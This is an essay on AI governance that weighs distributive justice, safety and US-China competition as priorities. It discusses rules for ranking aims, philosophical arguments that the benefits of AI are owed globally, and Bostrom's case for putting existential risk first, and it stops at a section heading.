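# Distributive Justice, Safety and Great-Power Competition as Priorities in AI Governance

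## The three priorities and what it means to rank them

AI governance consists of the laws, policies, norms and institutions that shape how people build and use artificial intelligence (AI). In *AI Governance*, the political scientist Allan Dafoe also uses the term for the aspiration that these arrangements lead to good decisions. People who share this aspiration disagree about what good decisions should mainly achieve. Some put distributive justice first and ask whether the gains from AI will reach people in poor countries as well as rich ones. Others put safety first, meaning the prevention of serious harm from misuse, malfunction, or humans losing control of AI systems. Others put competition first, meaning the rivalry between states (above all the United States and China) for a lead in AI and influence over its rules.

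Official documents already show the split. *Intelligent Cause Prioritisation?* (2026) found that national AI strategies in Africa present the technology first as a way to catch up economically and generally treat risk as secondary; Nigeria ties AI to its ambition of becoming a trillion-dollar economy. *A summer of AI summits reveals a widening US-China divide* (Tanner, Kerry and colleagues, 2026) reports that in a United Nations consultation before a July 2026 meeting, governments ranked help with skills and infrastructure first, while most other groups ranked safety first.

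No single body can settle the matter. States pass binding laws and decide which chips and models may cross their borders. The UN gives all 193 members a seat, but its dialogue on AI cannot bind them. The G7 and G20, two groups of large economies, issue declarations that members are free to ignore. Standards bodies such as the International Organization for Standardization write technical specifications that laws and contracts may later cite. Companies decide what to build and when to release it, and their chief executives now join heads of government at some meetings.

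### Large gains and fair shares

Wanting AI to produce large gains is different from wanting those gains divided fairly, because a policy can raise the total while making the division less fair. Aggregate benefit is the total gain, whoever receives it. Distributive justice is the part of ethics concerned with who should receive which share of benefits and burdens.

For the *World Trade Report 2025*, economists at the World Trade Organization (WTO) simulated how AI might raise incomes by 2040, under various assumptions about how far poorer economies catch up in digital technology. World output rises by 12 to 13 per cent in every scenario, but low-income economies gain 8 per cent if their digital infrastructure stays behind, 11 per cent if it improves, and 15 per cent if they also adopt AI widely. Someone who cared only about aggregate benefit would have almost no reason to prefer one scenario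 to another, because low-income economies make up so little of world output that nearly doubling their gain barely changes the total. The scenarios differ much more in how the gains are distributed. In the 8 per cent scenario, high-income economies gain 14 per cent and pull further ahead. Because these are simulations, the exact figures deserve less trust than the pattern.

Even in the 15 per cent scenario, people could disagree about whether the outcome is fair. If an income of $1,000 rose by 15 per cent and one of $50,000 rose by 12 per cent, the first would grow by $150 and the second by $6,000. The ratio between them would narrow, but the gap in dollars would widen. National averages also don't show inequality within countries. In the same simulations, the return on capital rises relative to wages by about 14 percentage points, so a country could catch up with richer neighbours while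 its wage-earners fall behind its owners of capital.

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Distributive Justice* points out that existing rules already produce one distribution rather than another, so deciding to keep them is also a position on distributive justice. Governments sometimes hope to postpone the question of who gains from AI until the technology matures, but by doing so they in effect accept today's distribution for the time being.

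Philosophers worked out most principles of distributive justice for a single society, and they disagree about whether these principles also hold between countries. Gabriel and Kasirzadeh (2026), in *The Case for Globally Beneficial Technology*, defend an international claim: everyone is entitled to benefit materially from advanced technologies such as AI. The benefits they mean are goods and services that a person is actually in a position to enjoy, not just theoretical opportunities. They distinguish this claim from any right to a say in governing the technology and from the need to control its risks. They also describe their case as pro tanto, meaning it has real moral weight but other considerations can outweigh it, so a reader could accept all of it and still rank safety higher.

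Safety is a matter of both efficiency and fairness. *Public Policy and Superintelligent AI* (Bostrom, Dafoe and Flynn, 2020) places it under efficiency, a heading that covers whatever protects or increases the total benefits, because a catastrophe could destroy the gains before anyone divided them. But safety also raises the question of who bears the risk. The paper gives the example of a girl in a village in Azerbaijan who has never heard of AI but would share the risk if someone built a machine far more capable than humans. It argues that fairness requires that she also get a share of the benefits if things turn out well.

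Competition differs from the other two priorities because a lead is relative. All countries could become safer or richer at once, but they cannot all be ahead. Dafoe worries that rivals will give up anything of value for an advantage, including safety, privacy, equality and sustainability. People who want their own country to lead often answer that the lead is a means to the other aims, which would fare worse if the rival had it.

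### Where the aims draw on the same resources

Much of the disagreement over these priorities arises because governments often can't pursue them all at once. Diplomatic time, for example, is limited. The UN's July 2026 meeting gave 193 states two days to cover four themes, including the AI divide and the safety of AI systems, so more time on one theme left less for the others.

The same trade-off applies to money. The US State Department plans to spend between $1 million and $50 million on each of three agreements for a platform that speeds up shipments of chips and critical minerals among partner countries. As Tanner and colleagues report, the funds come from the CHIPS Act, the 2022 law that subsidises American chipmaking. Whatever the platform's merits, money spent on it is not available to train regulators in Lagos.

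Compute, the chips and data centres needed to train and run AI models, is even scarcer. According to the UN's scientific panel on AI, the United States has roughly 75 per cent of the computing power in the world's 500 largest AI supercomputers and China has roughly 15 per cent, leaving about a tenth for all other countries. While a company is using its chips to test a model for dangerous behaviour, those chips are not available to train its next model or for a university in Nairobi to use.

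Sometimes priorities compete over the wording of a rule. A US executive order of June 2026 sets up a voluntary scheme in which developers give the government access to certain frontier models (models at or near the most capable of their time) for up to 30 days before release. It also disclaims any compulsory licensing. A longer, compulsory window would have given officials more time to examine the models but made American firms release them later, so the drafters had to choose between more review time and earlier release.

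Other governance work serves several aims at once. *International Institutions for Advanced AI* (Ho, Barnhart and colleagues, 2023) includes a table of eight tasks that an international body might take on and the objectives each would serve. The table marks building expert consensus on opportunities and risks as "yes" for both spreading useful technology and keeping AI safe. It marks controlling inputs such as chips as "yes" for managing geopolitical risk, "maybe" for safety and "no" for spreading technology. Widening access to the most advanced systems helps development directly, but general-purpose AI is dual-use, so the same system can serve a clinic or a weapons programme. A "no" in the table means only that a task does not help an objective, not that it harms it, so the table probably understates the conflicts.

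Dafoe thinks it is often a mistake to treat AI ethics and work on extreme risks as rival camps, because their research and policy work overlap so much. That is plausible for the science they share, but much less plausible for decisions about who gets chips.

### Four meanings of "first"

When people have to choose between aims, they say that one "comes first". The phrase can mean at least four things, and a hypothetical example with invented figures shows how much the differences matter. Suppose a government that leads in AI must choose among three policies. Under Guard, it tightly restricts access to its best models and releases little. Under Share, it gives vetted foreign partners access to those models and help using them. Under Sprint, it builds and sells as fast as it can.

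| Policy | Chance of catastrophe | Income gain for the poorest fifth of the world | National lead |
|---|---|---|---|
| Guard | 1% | 4% | 6 months |
| Share | 2% | 14% | 4 months |
| Sprint | 3% | 10% | 24 months |

Suppose too that this government cares most about safety, next about the poorest, and last about its lead. It still can't decide what to do from that ranking alone.

Under a lexical priority, a lower aim counts only once the government has fully achieved the higher one. The name comes from dictionaries, which sort words by their first letter and turn to the second only to break a tie. The government compares the chances of catastrophe, finds Guard lowest, and stops. The 14 per cent gain for the poorest under Share never enters into it, and nor would 40 per cent. (With the poorest at the top of the list the same rule would give Share, and with the lead at the top, Sprint.)

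The best-known user of such rankings is the philosopher John Rawls, who in *A Theory of Justice* (1999) put equal basic liberties above the distribution of wealth. He also put a fair distribution above the largest sum of advantages (*Rawls's Principles of Justice*, a Pomona College course handout). But he required the higher aim to make a definite demand that people can fulfil, because otherwise the lower aims would never come into play. Equal liberty may meet this condition, but eliminating the chance of catastrophe does not, since there is always another precaution to take. A lexical rule also lets the smallest difference in estimated risk decide between policies, even though nobody can measure the chance of catastrophe to the nearest percentage point.

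In *Here, I refute lexical priority theories in ethics*, the philosopher Michael Huemer challenges the same weakness by asking how lexical priority applies to an act that only might violate the higher aim. If the rule forbids any nonzero risk of a violation, nobody may do anything. If it forbids only acts that are certain to violate the aim, it almost never applies, because almost nothing is certain.

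The obvious fix is a threshold, a minimum that the government must reach on one aim before it pursues the others freely. If the government caps the chance of catastrophe at 2 per cent, it rules out Sprint but can still choose Guard or Share. It then picks Share because its next priority is the poorest. A threshold can also protect the poor. Sufficientarians, whom Gabriel and Kasirzadeh mention among theorists of global justice, hold that distributive justice should keep everyone above a certain minimum, such as the means for a decent life.

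Huemer objects to thresholds too, because risks add up. He imagines a court that convicts anyone at least 95 per cent likely to be guilty. If it convicts two defendants who are each 96 per cent likely to be guilty, the chance that at least one is innocent is 7.84 per cent, which is more than the 5 per cent the court accepts for a single defendant. Similarly, two AI models that each carry an independent 1.5 per cent chance of catastrophe would both pass a 2 per cent test, though together they carry a risk of nearly 3 per cent. It does seem odd that the verdict should depend on whether the two releases count as one act or two. This is a good argument against treating the threshold as a deep moral boundary, but a weaker one against a regulator who admits that the number is a convention and applies it to a year's total risk instead of to each release. A year is also an arbitrary period, but regulators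 routinely use arbitrary limits.

Under a weighted priority, a large enough gain on a lower aim can outweigh a small loss on a higher one. Suppose each percentage point of gain for the poorest counts for 1 point, each month of lead for half a point, and each percentage point of catastrophe for minus 4. Guard scores 4 + 3 − 4 = 3, Share scores 14 + 2 − 8 = 8, and Sprint scores 10 + 12 − 12 = 10, so the government picks Sprint. The same table and the same order of concern have produced three different policies under three rules. The weights matter as much as the rule. If the penalty for catastrophe rises from 4 to 7, the government picks Share, and if it rises to 10, the government picks Guard.

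Rawls drew trade-offs of this kind as curves on a graph, with total satisfaction along one axis and equality up the other. Each curve joins combinations that a person judges equally just, and its slope shows how much of one that person would give up for a little more of the other. He expected the slope to change, because as equality falls, it takes a larger increase in total satisfaction to make up for each further loss. The points system above is cruder because its weights are fixed. Two people can accept both principles and draw quite different curves, and Rawls thought that if neither can give reasons for the weights, they have no way to continue a rational discussion. This is the main drawback of the weighted approach. Risk is easy to include, by multiplying a harm by its probability, but somebody has to decide how much weight to give a catastrophe and defend that choice.

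A constraint limits how a government may pursue any of its aims. Course notes from Pomona College explain that the philosopher Robert Nozick thought of rights this way: an innocent person's rights restrict what a sheriff may do, even if violating them would do more good overall. Gabriel and Kasirzadeh treat human rights as a constraint on the uses of AI and would restrict applications that extend surveillance by authoritarian states. Suppose Sprint involves selling such tools to a government that persecutes dissidents. The constraint rules out Sprint before the options are scored, and the weighted rule then picks Share from those that remain. A constraint removes options without ranking the rest, so it has to be combined with another rule.

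Bostrom and colleagues ask in which direction the prospect of very capable AI should push the weights people already have, without arguing for any particular weights. On sharing, their answer depends on how rich AI might make the world. They imagine a state so wealthy that 0.1 per cent of its output, spent on foreign aid, would give everybody on Earth an excellent quality of life. Giving 10 per cent instead might not matter very much, but giving nothing would matter enormously. The world is far from that rich. By their estimate, output would have to grow 50 to 75 times over before 5 per cent of it could pay every person $40,000 a year. If the world did become that rich, a government that gave the world's poor even a tiny weight would do almost as well by them as a generous one. But a government that put its national lead lexically first might still give them nothing, because it could always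 spend a little more on staying ahead.

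## The moral case that AI's benefits are owed to everyone

A leading country that gives nothing to people abroad does wrong only if those people have some claim on what it holds. Gabriel and Kasirzadeh, who work at the AI company Google DeepMind but write in a personal capacity, argue that people abroad do have such a claim. Their Central Claim is that advanced technologies belong to the world, meaning that "everyone has a claim to benefit materially from their invention and use".

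A technology counts as "advanced" here if it profoundly changes many parts of life and if people can expect enormous good from it when they distribute and use it well. The steam engine and the semiconductor changed life in this way, and the authors expect AI to do so too, though they accept that the claim may not cover AI if it doesn't. They leave open how people should receive the benefit. Free access, low prices, a public service or a share of the profits could each satisfy the claim, provided that people actually get something.

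An invention can save more lives when its owners share it. In the early 1600s the Chamberlens, a family of London barber-surgeons, developed obstetric forceps, which made many difficult births survivable. They kept the instrument secret for more than three generations to protect their business. After the Flemish surgeon Jan Palfijn demonstrated a similar device in 1723, doctors adopted forceps within a decade. In 1959, by contrast, Volvo let every carmaker use Nils Bohlin's three-point seat belt without paying royalties. The belt has saved an estimated 250,000 to 350,000 lives in the United States alone.

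Most people will agree that Volvo was right to share its seat belt patent, but the comparison makes sharing AI look easier than it is. Volvo could share the patent at almost no cost, and nobody can turn a seat belt into a weapon. Running an AI model takes chips and electricity for every user, and some users may be dangerous.

### Need, cost and luck

The 1948 Universal Declaration of Human Rights contains something close to the Central Claim. Article 27 gives everyone a right "to share in scientific advancement and its benefits". Latin American delegates championed the provision because they saw access to science as a condition of economic development. The French jurist René Cassin, who helped draft the declaration, regarded science as part of humanity's common heritage. The International Covenant on Economic, Social and Cultural Rights, a 1966 treaty, repeats the right and requires states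 to help spread science.

Gabriel and Kasirzadeh base their human-rights argument on a short list of basic needs, such as food, health, shelter and education, rather than on these texts, because the legal list of rights has grown long enough to include paid holidays. If people have a right to have these basic needs met, and a technology is necessary to meet them, then people have a claim to the technology. A drug that offers the only protection in an epidemic is a clear case.

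AI rarely passes that test today, as the paper admits, so the paper loosens it. A technology can then qualify by being the best feasible way of meeting a need, even if other ways exist. Mobile phones have helped people in low-income countries earn a living, learn and get health information without waiting for better institutions or for foreign aid with conditions attached. But whether AI is the best feasible way to teach children to read, for example, depends on what a government could achieve by spending the same money on teachers. Each use of AI needs its own comparison, and the evidence for phones doesn't settle the question for AI.

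Everyone has human rights, but this argument gives a claim to AI's benefits only to people whose rights go unfulfilled, and only until their needs are met. The paper concedes this limit, which it calls a cap. The cap may rise over time, because if AI makes good medical care cheap, a minimally decent life may come to include it. Although human rights bind states first, the paper argues that the duty should fall on companies because, when states fail, responsibility passes to whoever is best able to help.

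Arguments from beneficence, the duty to do good, set no upper limit on the benefits owed. The strictest version comes from act consequentialism, the theory that each of us must always bring about the best overall outcome. Many philosophers reject this as far too demanding, so Gabriel and Kasirzadeh offer a weaker principle, that anyone who can do an enormous amount of good with only minor sacrifice ought to do it. This principle covers every kind of benefit, even when the recipients aren't desperate.

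Advanced AI, however, costs a great deal to build. The paper replies that the cost matters morally only relative to the good AI would do, and a few billion dollars is small beside gains to billions of people. But if "minor" can mean any sum that is small relative to the benefit, the weak principle becomes almost as demanding as the one it replaced. The paper acknowledges that a rival view, on which the absolute cost always matters, deserves more scrutiny. A better reply might separate the cost of building a model from the cost of sharing it. If a company would build the model anyway for customers in rich countries, helping a clinic in Malawi costs it only the extra computing and support, which is often a modest sum, plus any sales it gives up.

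The argument from circumstances of birth appeals to fairness. A child born in sub-Saharan Africa is fifteen times as likely to die before age five as a child born in a high-income country, and neither child chose where to be born. Luck egalitarians hold that it is unjust for some people to be worse off than others through no fault of their own. Since access to technology does much to widen or narrow such gaps, people who control the technology should use it to narrow them.

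This argument applies worldwide for as long as unchosen inequality lasts. It doesn't depend on a theory about who caused poverty, so historians can't easily refute it. But on its own it doesn't show that people born with the best prospects are owed anything, so it is less universal than the Central Claim.

Critics can ask why the unlucky should receive technology instead of money. Gabriel and Kasirzadeh answer that rich countries are not transferring enough money, and that technology shapes people's later opportunities. It is harder to answer someone who agrees that the world is unfair but denies that this gives anybody a duty to change it. Some philosophers think we have such duties only to people we have wronged or share institutions with. Gabriel and Kasirzadeh write that defenders of the argument may "simply dig in and hold the line", but this won't persuade anyone who starts from the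 opposite view. In their remaining two arguments, they try to avoid the stalemate by pointing to existing ties between AI developers and the rest of the world.

### Shared knowledge and the inventor's return

AI developers build on a great deal of earlier work. The logic in their machines goes back to mathematicians such as Leibniz and Boole, and their staff studied at universities that the public helped pay for. They train their models partly on what millions of people have written. Gabriel and Kasirzadeh call this inheritance the global tree of knowledge and draw two arguments from it.

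One argument is based on the past. Generations have kept science going for the common good, and it has a norm that the sociologist Robert Merton called communalism, which is that people who draw on the common pool of knowledge should add to it, usually by publishing research. Where a technology can also cause serious harm, the authors accept limits on sharing knowledge and suggest that developers give something back through useful tools and services.

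The other argument concerns people who contribute now, including rare-earth miners, teachers and taxpayers. Fair reciprocity requires that everyone who contributes to a joint effort gets something back. According to this argument, wages and taxes already repay some of these people but probably don't repay everyone fairly.

Nozick famously objected to debts of this kind in *Anarchy, State, and Utopia* (1974). Suppose your neighbours set up a public address system and take turns running it for a day, playing records and telling stories. You have enjoyed listening from your window, and now it is your turn. Nozick thought you have no obligation to give up your day, because other people can't put you in debt by giving you things you never asked for. By the same reasoning, a company owes nothing for the free knowledge that was already available when it was founded.

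Gabriel and Kasirzadeh answer that AI companies do much more than listen at the window, since they collect public knowledge on an industrial scale, train models on it and sell the result. They also argue that Nozick was asking which debts others may collect by force, and a company could act unfairly even if nobody had the right to force it to pay. These replies seem right, but they show only that AI companies owe something to someone, not that they owe it to everyone.

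Gabriel and Kasirzadeh acknowledge that fishers, young children and people on remote islands may have contributed nothing to AI. They reply that nobody can trace each person's contribution, so the best practical course is to share the benefits with everyone. This is a sensible rule of thumb, but it doesn't prove that each person has a claim. Taken strictly, reciprocity might also favour the countries with the best laboratories, because they contributed most. Gabriel and Kasirzadeh also mention the argument that the Earth's natural resources are common property, so anyone who uses them to build AI owes everyone a return. That would include the islanders, but it depends on a much more contested premise.

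People who invent things also have a claim to benefit from them. Nozick held that people are entitled to whatever they acquire justly, however unequal the resulting distribution. He gave the example of a medical researcher who makes a cure from easily available materials and will sell it only on his own terms. Nozick thought the researcher wrongs nobody, because he leaves nobody worse off than if he had never made the cure, and the Chamberlens could have defended themselves in the same way.

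Nozick accepted a limit on patents, because a patent can stop a second person from using what she invented independently. He suggested that patents might expire after roughly the time an independent discovery would have taken. But this limit would not have affected the Chamberlens, who relied on secrecy, and it would do little about AI companies that keep their models' parameters secret.

Gabriel and Kasirzadeh question where such a strong right could come from. If I own something exclusively, everyone else has a duty to leave it alone, and it is hard to explain how my work by itself could place that duty on them. It is even harder if they helped produce the thing or urgently need it.

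On this view, inventors still deserve a return. Article 27 itself protects the "moral and material interests" of people who produce scientific work. Effort and large contributions may deserve a reward, and developers need some reason to keep investing. But inventors have no right to exclusive benefit. Some people may get more than others, as long as everyone gets something significant.

In this form, the Central Claim is easier to accept, partly because nobody has said how much "something significant" is. AI companies already sell their products across much of the world and give some versions away. The authors accept that ordinary sales can sometimes fulfill the duty, though they doubt that markets alone will be enough for a technology as important as AI. Proposals such as the Windfall Clause, under which companies would promise in advance to share extreme profits, try to specify how much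 is owed. The philosophical case doesn't include a figure, and much of the practical disagreement is likely to be about the amount.

### Whether justice stops at the border

The argument from global economic institutions starts from Rawls's view that principles of justice govern a society's main institutions, because these divide the gains from cooperation and shape people's lives whether or not they agreed to them. Gabriel and Kasirzadeh argue that the world economy now does much the same. Billions of people cooperate through trade under rules enforced by treaties and sanctions, and hardly anyone can opt out. If justice applies to national institutions for these reasons, it should apply to international ones too.

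The world economy is unjust by almost any standard. Hunger affects 650 million people, and stunting affects 150 million children. Trade rules often shelter industries in rich countries while exposing those in poor ones. Other rules let a country's political elite sell its natural resources, whatever the population thinks. The authors argue that people with power in an unjust system share a duty to correct it, and that AI gives its developers unusual power to do so. The economists Anton Korinek and Joseph Stiglitz warn that without such efforts, AI could reverse some of what developing countries have gained from trade.

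This argument covers nearly everyone, since nearly everyone lives under the rules of the world economy. How much sharing it requires depends on the principle of justice. A sufficientarian would stop once everyone had a decent minimum, while an egalitarian would continue well beyond it. Because the argument treats sharing AI's benefits as a remedy for existing injustice, it would weaken if governments made the rules of trade fair.

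Rawls himself rejected the step from national to global institutions. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *International Distributive Justice* (2013) lists the eight principles in his book *The Law of Peoples*. Among other things, peoples must keep treaties, honour human rights, go to war only in self-defence, and assist other peoples whose circumstances prevent them from having a just or decent government. None of the eight resembles the difference principle, his rule that inequalities within a society must work to the greatest benefit of its worst-off members.

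He had two main reasons. He imagined representatives of different peoples choosing the principles without knowing how rich or powerful their own people were. They would know they had enough to run decent institutions, and he thought they would need no more than that. He also believed a country's prosperity depends mainly on its political culture and institutions. On this view, rich countries should help a poor one build schools, courts and ministries that can make use of AI. Once it had a decent government, they would owe it nothing more, however large the gap between them.

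AI could weaken the case for Rawls's belief about prosperity. If a country's income came to depend heavily on chips and models that a few foreign companies control, the quality of its own institutions would explain less of its success or failure. Someone who accepted the rest of Rawls's view would then have less reason to limit international duties to assistance. Whether AI will have this effect is an empirical question.

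Thomas Nagel (2015) defends a similar limit for different reasons in *El problema de la justicia global*, the Spanish translation of his 2005 article. He begins with Thomas Hobbes's view that justice is impossible without a sovereign. Nagel argues that just institutions need many people to follow the same rules for a long time, and that people can rely on one another to do that only if a state can enforce the rules.

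He then argues that citizens owe each other more than they owe foreigners because a state forces its citizens to obey rules that it also makes in their name. Citizens are both subject to the rules and, in a sense, joint authors of them, so they are entitled to ask why the rules leave some of them worse off for arbitrary reasons. Trading partners don't stand in this relation, and neither do foreigners who are subject to another country's immigration laws. The state enforces those laws against them but doesn't claim to act for them or ask them to accept its authority. It must respect their human rights, but it need not give their interests equal weight.

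Suppose the United States used export controls to stop a Kenyan university from buying advanced chips. On Nagel's view, American officials would have to respect Kenyans' basic rights, but they would not owe Kenyans an explanation of why Kenyan interests counted for less than American ones.

Oddly, this seems to mean that a government owes less justification to the people it coerces if it doesn't claim to represent them. Nagel says that a colonial power owes justice to its subjects because it demands their obedience as participants in a legal system that supposedly serves them. So a foreign power owes equality to people it governs, but not to people it merely keeps away from something valuable. Nagel can defend this distinction, but anyone who thinks coercion is what calls for justification will find it hard to accept.

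He does hold that we owe some minimal concern to anyone facing starvation or early death from preventable disease, whether or not we share institutions with them. Gabriel and Kasirzadeh quote this point at the start of their human-rights argument. One in ten people still live on less than $3 a day, and both sides would agree that richer people should help them.

Gabriel and Kasirzadeh disagree with Nagel about what is owed to people who have enough to live on. A nurse in Ghana might have enough to eat and still earn a small fraction of what a German nurse earns. Gabriel and Kasirzadeh think she has a claim on the gains from AI, while on Nagel's account she has no such claim of justice against people abroad. Nagel finds the choice between the two views difficult but thinks his own is probably correct, and he admits that it is very convenient for people in rich nations.

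Charles Beitz and Thomas Pogge, both quoted in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, had already argued against Rawls's limit in the 1970s and 1980s. Beitz argued that countries that depend on one another economically form a single scheme of cooperation, so national borders don't mark the limits of social obligation. Rawls asks people to choose principles from behind a veil of ignorance, without knowing their place in society, and Beitz thought the veil should hide their nationality too. Pogge called nationality "just one further deep contingency", like race or social class, and argued that if Rawls objects when class at birth decides how well people's lives go, he should also object when citizenship does.

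The political theorist Brian Barry replied that trade alone doesn't create this kind of cooperation. People traded pottery and weapons in prehistoric times, and nobody thinks this made the Beaker Folk and their trading partners a single enterprise. His reply is strong against an argument that relies only on the amount of trade, but weaker against one that relies on binding rules, since a government today can't ignore WTO rules as easily as a Bronze Age trader could find another buyer.

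Nagel also has an answer to Pogge. He reads Rawls as objecting to arbitrary inequality only when it comes from institutions for which citizens are jointly responsible, so Rawls can treat class and nationality differently without contradicting himself. The Mises Review's *Indifference to the World* (2005), a libertarian review of Nagel's article, concluded from this that Nagel had shown Rawls's whole theory to rest on an unfounded premise. An appeal to consistency therefore has limited force, because people can also make their views consistent by giving up equality at home.

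Simon Caney agrees with Beitz and argues in *Justice Beyond Borders* (2005) that the world economy should meet the same principles of justice as a national one. He also holds that duties of global justice bind individuals and companies as well as states, which matters for AI because companies build most of the leading systems.

In *Extra rempublicam nulla justitia?*, Cohen and Sabel (2006) respond to Nagel by rejecting the idea that only humanitarian standards apply without a strong state. They test this idea on bodies such as the WTO and the International Labour Organization. Gabriel and Kasirzadeh place them among theorists who favour principles of global justice somewhat weaker than those that apply within a state.

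This middle position seems the most useful one for AI. The rules that shape access to AI come from trade agreements, export controls and standards bodies, which govern much less than a state does but affect people far more than casual trade. It seems reasonable to expect those who make these rules to give real weight to everyone who lives under them. That would justify giving people in poor countries a substantial share of AI's benefits, but it probably wouldn't justify applying the same principles that apply between fellow citizens.

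### Justice within a country

Rawls and Nagel have no reason to object to the scope of the domestic version of the argument. *Toward a Theory of Justice for Artificial Intelligence* (Gabriel, 2022) applies Rawls's principles to AI within a single society. Courts use algorithms to help decide who gets bail, government agencies use them to decide who receives welfare, and banks use them to decide who can borrow. AI has therefore become part of the institutions that Rawls thought principles of justice should govern.

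Gabriel gives two grounds for this. Some institutions affect people's lives so deeply that they need to be justified to everyone. Others are needed to stop individually fair transactions from adding up, over time, to inequality so great that poor people must accept whatever terms the rich offer. AI now performs some of these institutions' functions, and can perform them badly. Gabriel cites the legal scholar Frank Pasquale on credit scores: if a system labels a borrower risky and the lender therefore charges more, the borrower becomes more likely to default.

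The difference principle sets a high standard. Suppose a welfare agency's poorest clients receive $10,000 a year. System A would save the agency the most money and raise these clients' income to $10,500. System B would cost more to run but raise it to $11,500. Both improve on the status quo, but the principle favours B unless the savings from A would help the same people more in some other way. Gabriel also thinks that people should be able to get a non-technical explanation of how such a system works, and that its operators should test it before using it.

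He doesn't think governments can leave fairness to taxes and transfers afterwards. A payment may replace lost income, but it won't necessarily restore the self-respect of someone a system has wrongly treated as a cheat. This also matters internationally, because under the Central Claim individual people are entitled to benefit. A foreign donor could give a government chips and models and find that the poorest citizens gained nothing, or that officials used the models to cut off those citizens' support.

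### Benefit, risk and a say

The Central Claim gives little help to a government that must weigh benefits against danger. In the earlier example of Guard, Share and Sprint, Share gave the poorest fifth of the world 10 percentage points more income than Guard but added one percentage point to the chance of catastrophe. The claim counts in favour of Share, but it doesn't settle whether the extra income is worth the extra risk. Gabriel and Kasirzadeh list factors that strengthen a claim, such as the severity of people's needs, the size of the possible benefit and the failure of others to help. But they don't explain how to weigh a stronger claim against a greater danger, and they say that overall judgments in particular cases remain complex.

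People can also receive benefits without any say in how others run the technology. A company could give free diagnostic software to every clinic in Malawi and still decide alone when to change or withdraw it. Malawi also has a seat in the UN's dialogue on AI, but the seat doesn't provide it with chips. New America's *Unlocking a Just AI Transition* (2023) calls for both benefits and a say, along with a way for people to seek redress when AI harms them. Gabriel and Kasirzadeh suggest, without developing the point, that wide access to technology may help prevent some people from dominating others. That seems doubtful when the access depends on a provider's goodwill.

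### Compensation for imposed risk

Gabriel and Kasirzadeh also mention, but don't develop, the argument that people who build AI expose others to risk and may owe them compensation for it. The girl in Azerbaijan whom Bostrom and colleagues describe may be owed such compensation, because she never agreed to the risk. The argument requires only that imposing a serious risk on someone without their consent gives them a claim to compensation, and that AI development imposes such a risk.

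Critics of the other arguments may find this one harder to dismiss, because it doesn't assume that people should be equal or that Azerbaijanis contributed to AI. Nagel holds that a state has a right to be left alone only if it doesn't harm others, and that citizens must contribute when their society owes compensation for harm it has done. In a chapter of *Anarchy, State, and Utopia* on risk and compensation, Nozick takes seriously the idea that people who endanger others may have to pay them. Neither was thinking of AI, but their objections to sharing don't obviously apply to compensation for harm or risk.

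Developers could owe enormous sums. Suppose they impose a one-in-a-thousand chance of death on each of 8 billion people, and a regulator values a life at $10 million. Developers would owe each person $10,000, or $80 trillion in total, which no company could pay. If they cut the risk to one in a million, the total would fall to $80 billion. On this view, developers who spend money on reducing the risk also reduce what they owe. Regulators would also have to use the same value for every life, because basing it on income would make it cheaper to endanger the poor.

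Compensating people for this risk raises several difficulties. Developers might reply that AI will also save lives by curing diseases, so that the girl's overall risk falls. That could be true, but only if the new medicines reach her village. Nobody can compensate the dead, so if the danger is human extinction, developers would have to pay beforehand or promise a share of the gains if all goes well. A payment also doesn't amount to consent. Many people would refuse $10,000 for a one-in-a-thousand chance of death, and they could reasonably ask developers to make the technology safer instead.

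## The case for putting safety first

People who put safety first argue that AI could cause harms that would be permanent, would fall on everyone, including people who had no part in building it, and would leave no gains to divide. For example, if an AI system helped someone release an engineered virus that killed most of humanity, the survivors could not undo it. By contrast, a government that distributes AI's benefits unfairly this decade can distribute them better in the next. So someone who cares most about poverty could still want governments to deal with catastrophic risk first.

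The contrast between permanent and correctable harm is less sharp than this suggests. If a child dies this year because her village has no clinic, that loss is permanent even if her country later gets richer. A global catastrophe is different because it might leave nobody to learn from it or rebuild. The philosopher Nick Bostrom has tried for more than twenty years to work out how much that difference should count.

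### What an existential catastrophe would destroy

Bostrom (2012), in *Existential Risk Prevention as Global Priority*, defines an existential risk as one that threatens to end Earth-originating intelligent life prematurely, or to destroy permanently and drastically its potential for a good future. The second half covers disasters that people survive, such as a world regime that permanently blocked all further progress. It might also cover a future in which a few owners of AI held everyone else in permanent subjection, though Bostrom doesn't give that example. Inequality doesn't count, however severe, as long as later generations can still reduce it.

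Bostrom borrows the philosopher Derek Parfit's comparison of three outcomes: peace, a nuclear war that kills 99 per cent of people, and a nuclear war that kills everyone. Most people think the biggest difference is between peace and the first war. Parfit thought the difference between the two wars was far greater, because the survivors of the first could rebuild, and their descendants might live on Earth for another billion years.

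If a billion people live on Earth at any one time for a billion years, and each lives for about a century, there will be ten thousand trillion (10^16) future lives. Cutting the risk of extinction by a millionth of one percentage point would then save 100 million lives in expectation (the number of lives at stake multiplied by the change in probability).

In *Astronomical Waste* (2003), Bostrom concluded that utilitarians should care much more about safety than speed, even though he estimated that if people eventually settle the galaxies around ours, more than ten trillion potential lives are lost for every second of delay. Galaxies last for billions of years, and one per cent of a billion years is 10 million years, so Bostrom reckons that cutting existential risk by one percentage point is worth a delay of more than 10 million years. People can realistically change the date of settlement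 only by years or decades.

Bostrom turns this into a rule called maxipok, which is to maximise the probability of an OK outcome, meaning any outcome without an existential catastrophe. Taken literally, the rule gives safety lexical priority, but he calls it a rule of thumb and accepts that people have other moral aims.

Some of Bostrom's arguments don't involve counting future people. He quotes the philosopher Robert Adams, who thought we owe some loyalty to humanity's shared projects, such as science and the search for a more just society. Bostrom also argues that we may be badly wrong about what a good future would look like, so we should make sure someone survives to find out.

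The philosopher David Thorstad argues in *High Risk, Low Reward* (2023) that calculations like Bostrom's overstate the value of reducing risk today. Suppose humanity faces a 20 per cent chance of extinction in every century. If it survives this century, it will last five centuries on average, counting this one. Its expected future today is therefore 0.8 × 5 = 4 centuries. If governments halve this century's risk, that rises to 0.9 × 5 = 4.5 centuries, a gain of half a century. Removing this century's risk would add only one century.

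The estimates become astronomical again if the danger is temporary. If the risk fell to one in 10,000 per century after this one, the same ten-point reduction would be worth about 1,000 centuries. Thorstad doubts that anyone has given good reasons to expect such a fall. Bostrom's reasons are that a disaster on one planet could not kill people living on many, and that a technologically mature civilisation would have few dangerous inventions left to discover. These are guesses about a very distant future, and a policy for the next decade shouldn't depend on them.

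With 8 billion people alive, each percentage point of extinction risk amounts to 80 million expected deaths, even without counting future generations. That is enough to make safety one of the most important aims a government can have, but the number is finite, so large gains elsewhere could sometimes outweigh a small increase in risk.

### Why states supply too little safety

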